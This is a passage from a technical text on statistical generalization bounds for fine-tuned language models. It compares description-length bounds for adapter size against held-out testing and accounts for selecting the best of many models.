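The same method could help choose the size of the adapter. Suppose someone cuts the adjustable numbers at each of the 249 places from 16 to one, keeping five levels for each. Even if all the levels are equally common, the description shrinks from about 9,300 bits to 660. On the mathematics prompts, the deduction falls by about 7 points, so the larger adapter gives the better guarantee only if it raises the measured score by more than that. For ordinary adapters or full retraining, the deductions exceed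 1, so comparing them doesn't help in choosing. A random-reward experiment could show how much more noise the larger class absorbs, but it would underestimate the amount for both classes.

Testing on held-out prompts would usually settle such comparisons more accurately than a description-length bound. The bound needs a great many prompts, and a developer who has that many can easily set aside a few thousand for testing. With only 1,000 prompts, a deduction of 10 points would require an update of about 10 bits, enough to pick one of a thousand possibilities. Testing on 500 of those prompts would give a deduction of about 7 points for an update of any length, but would leave only 500 for training.

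The simplest capacity bound becomes useful again when a developer tests many models on the same prompts and keeps the one with the best score. The relevant class is the set of models tested, not everything their parameters could represent. With one answer per prompt and 4,096 prompts, the deduction at 95% confidence is 1.9 points for one model and 3.5 points for the best of a thousand. This assumes the developer fixes the thousand models before seeing any test scores. If the scores guide further training, the class has to include every model that training could have produced under different scores, and it can quickly become too large for the bound to be useful.
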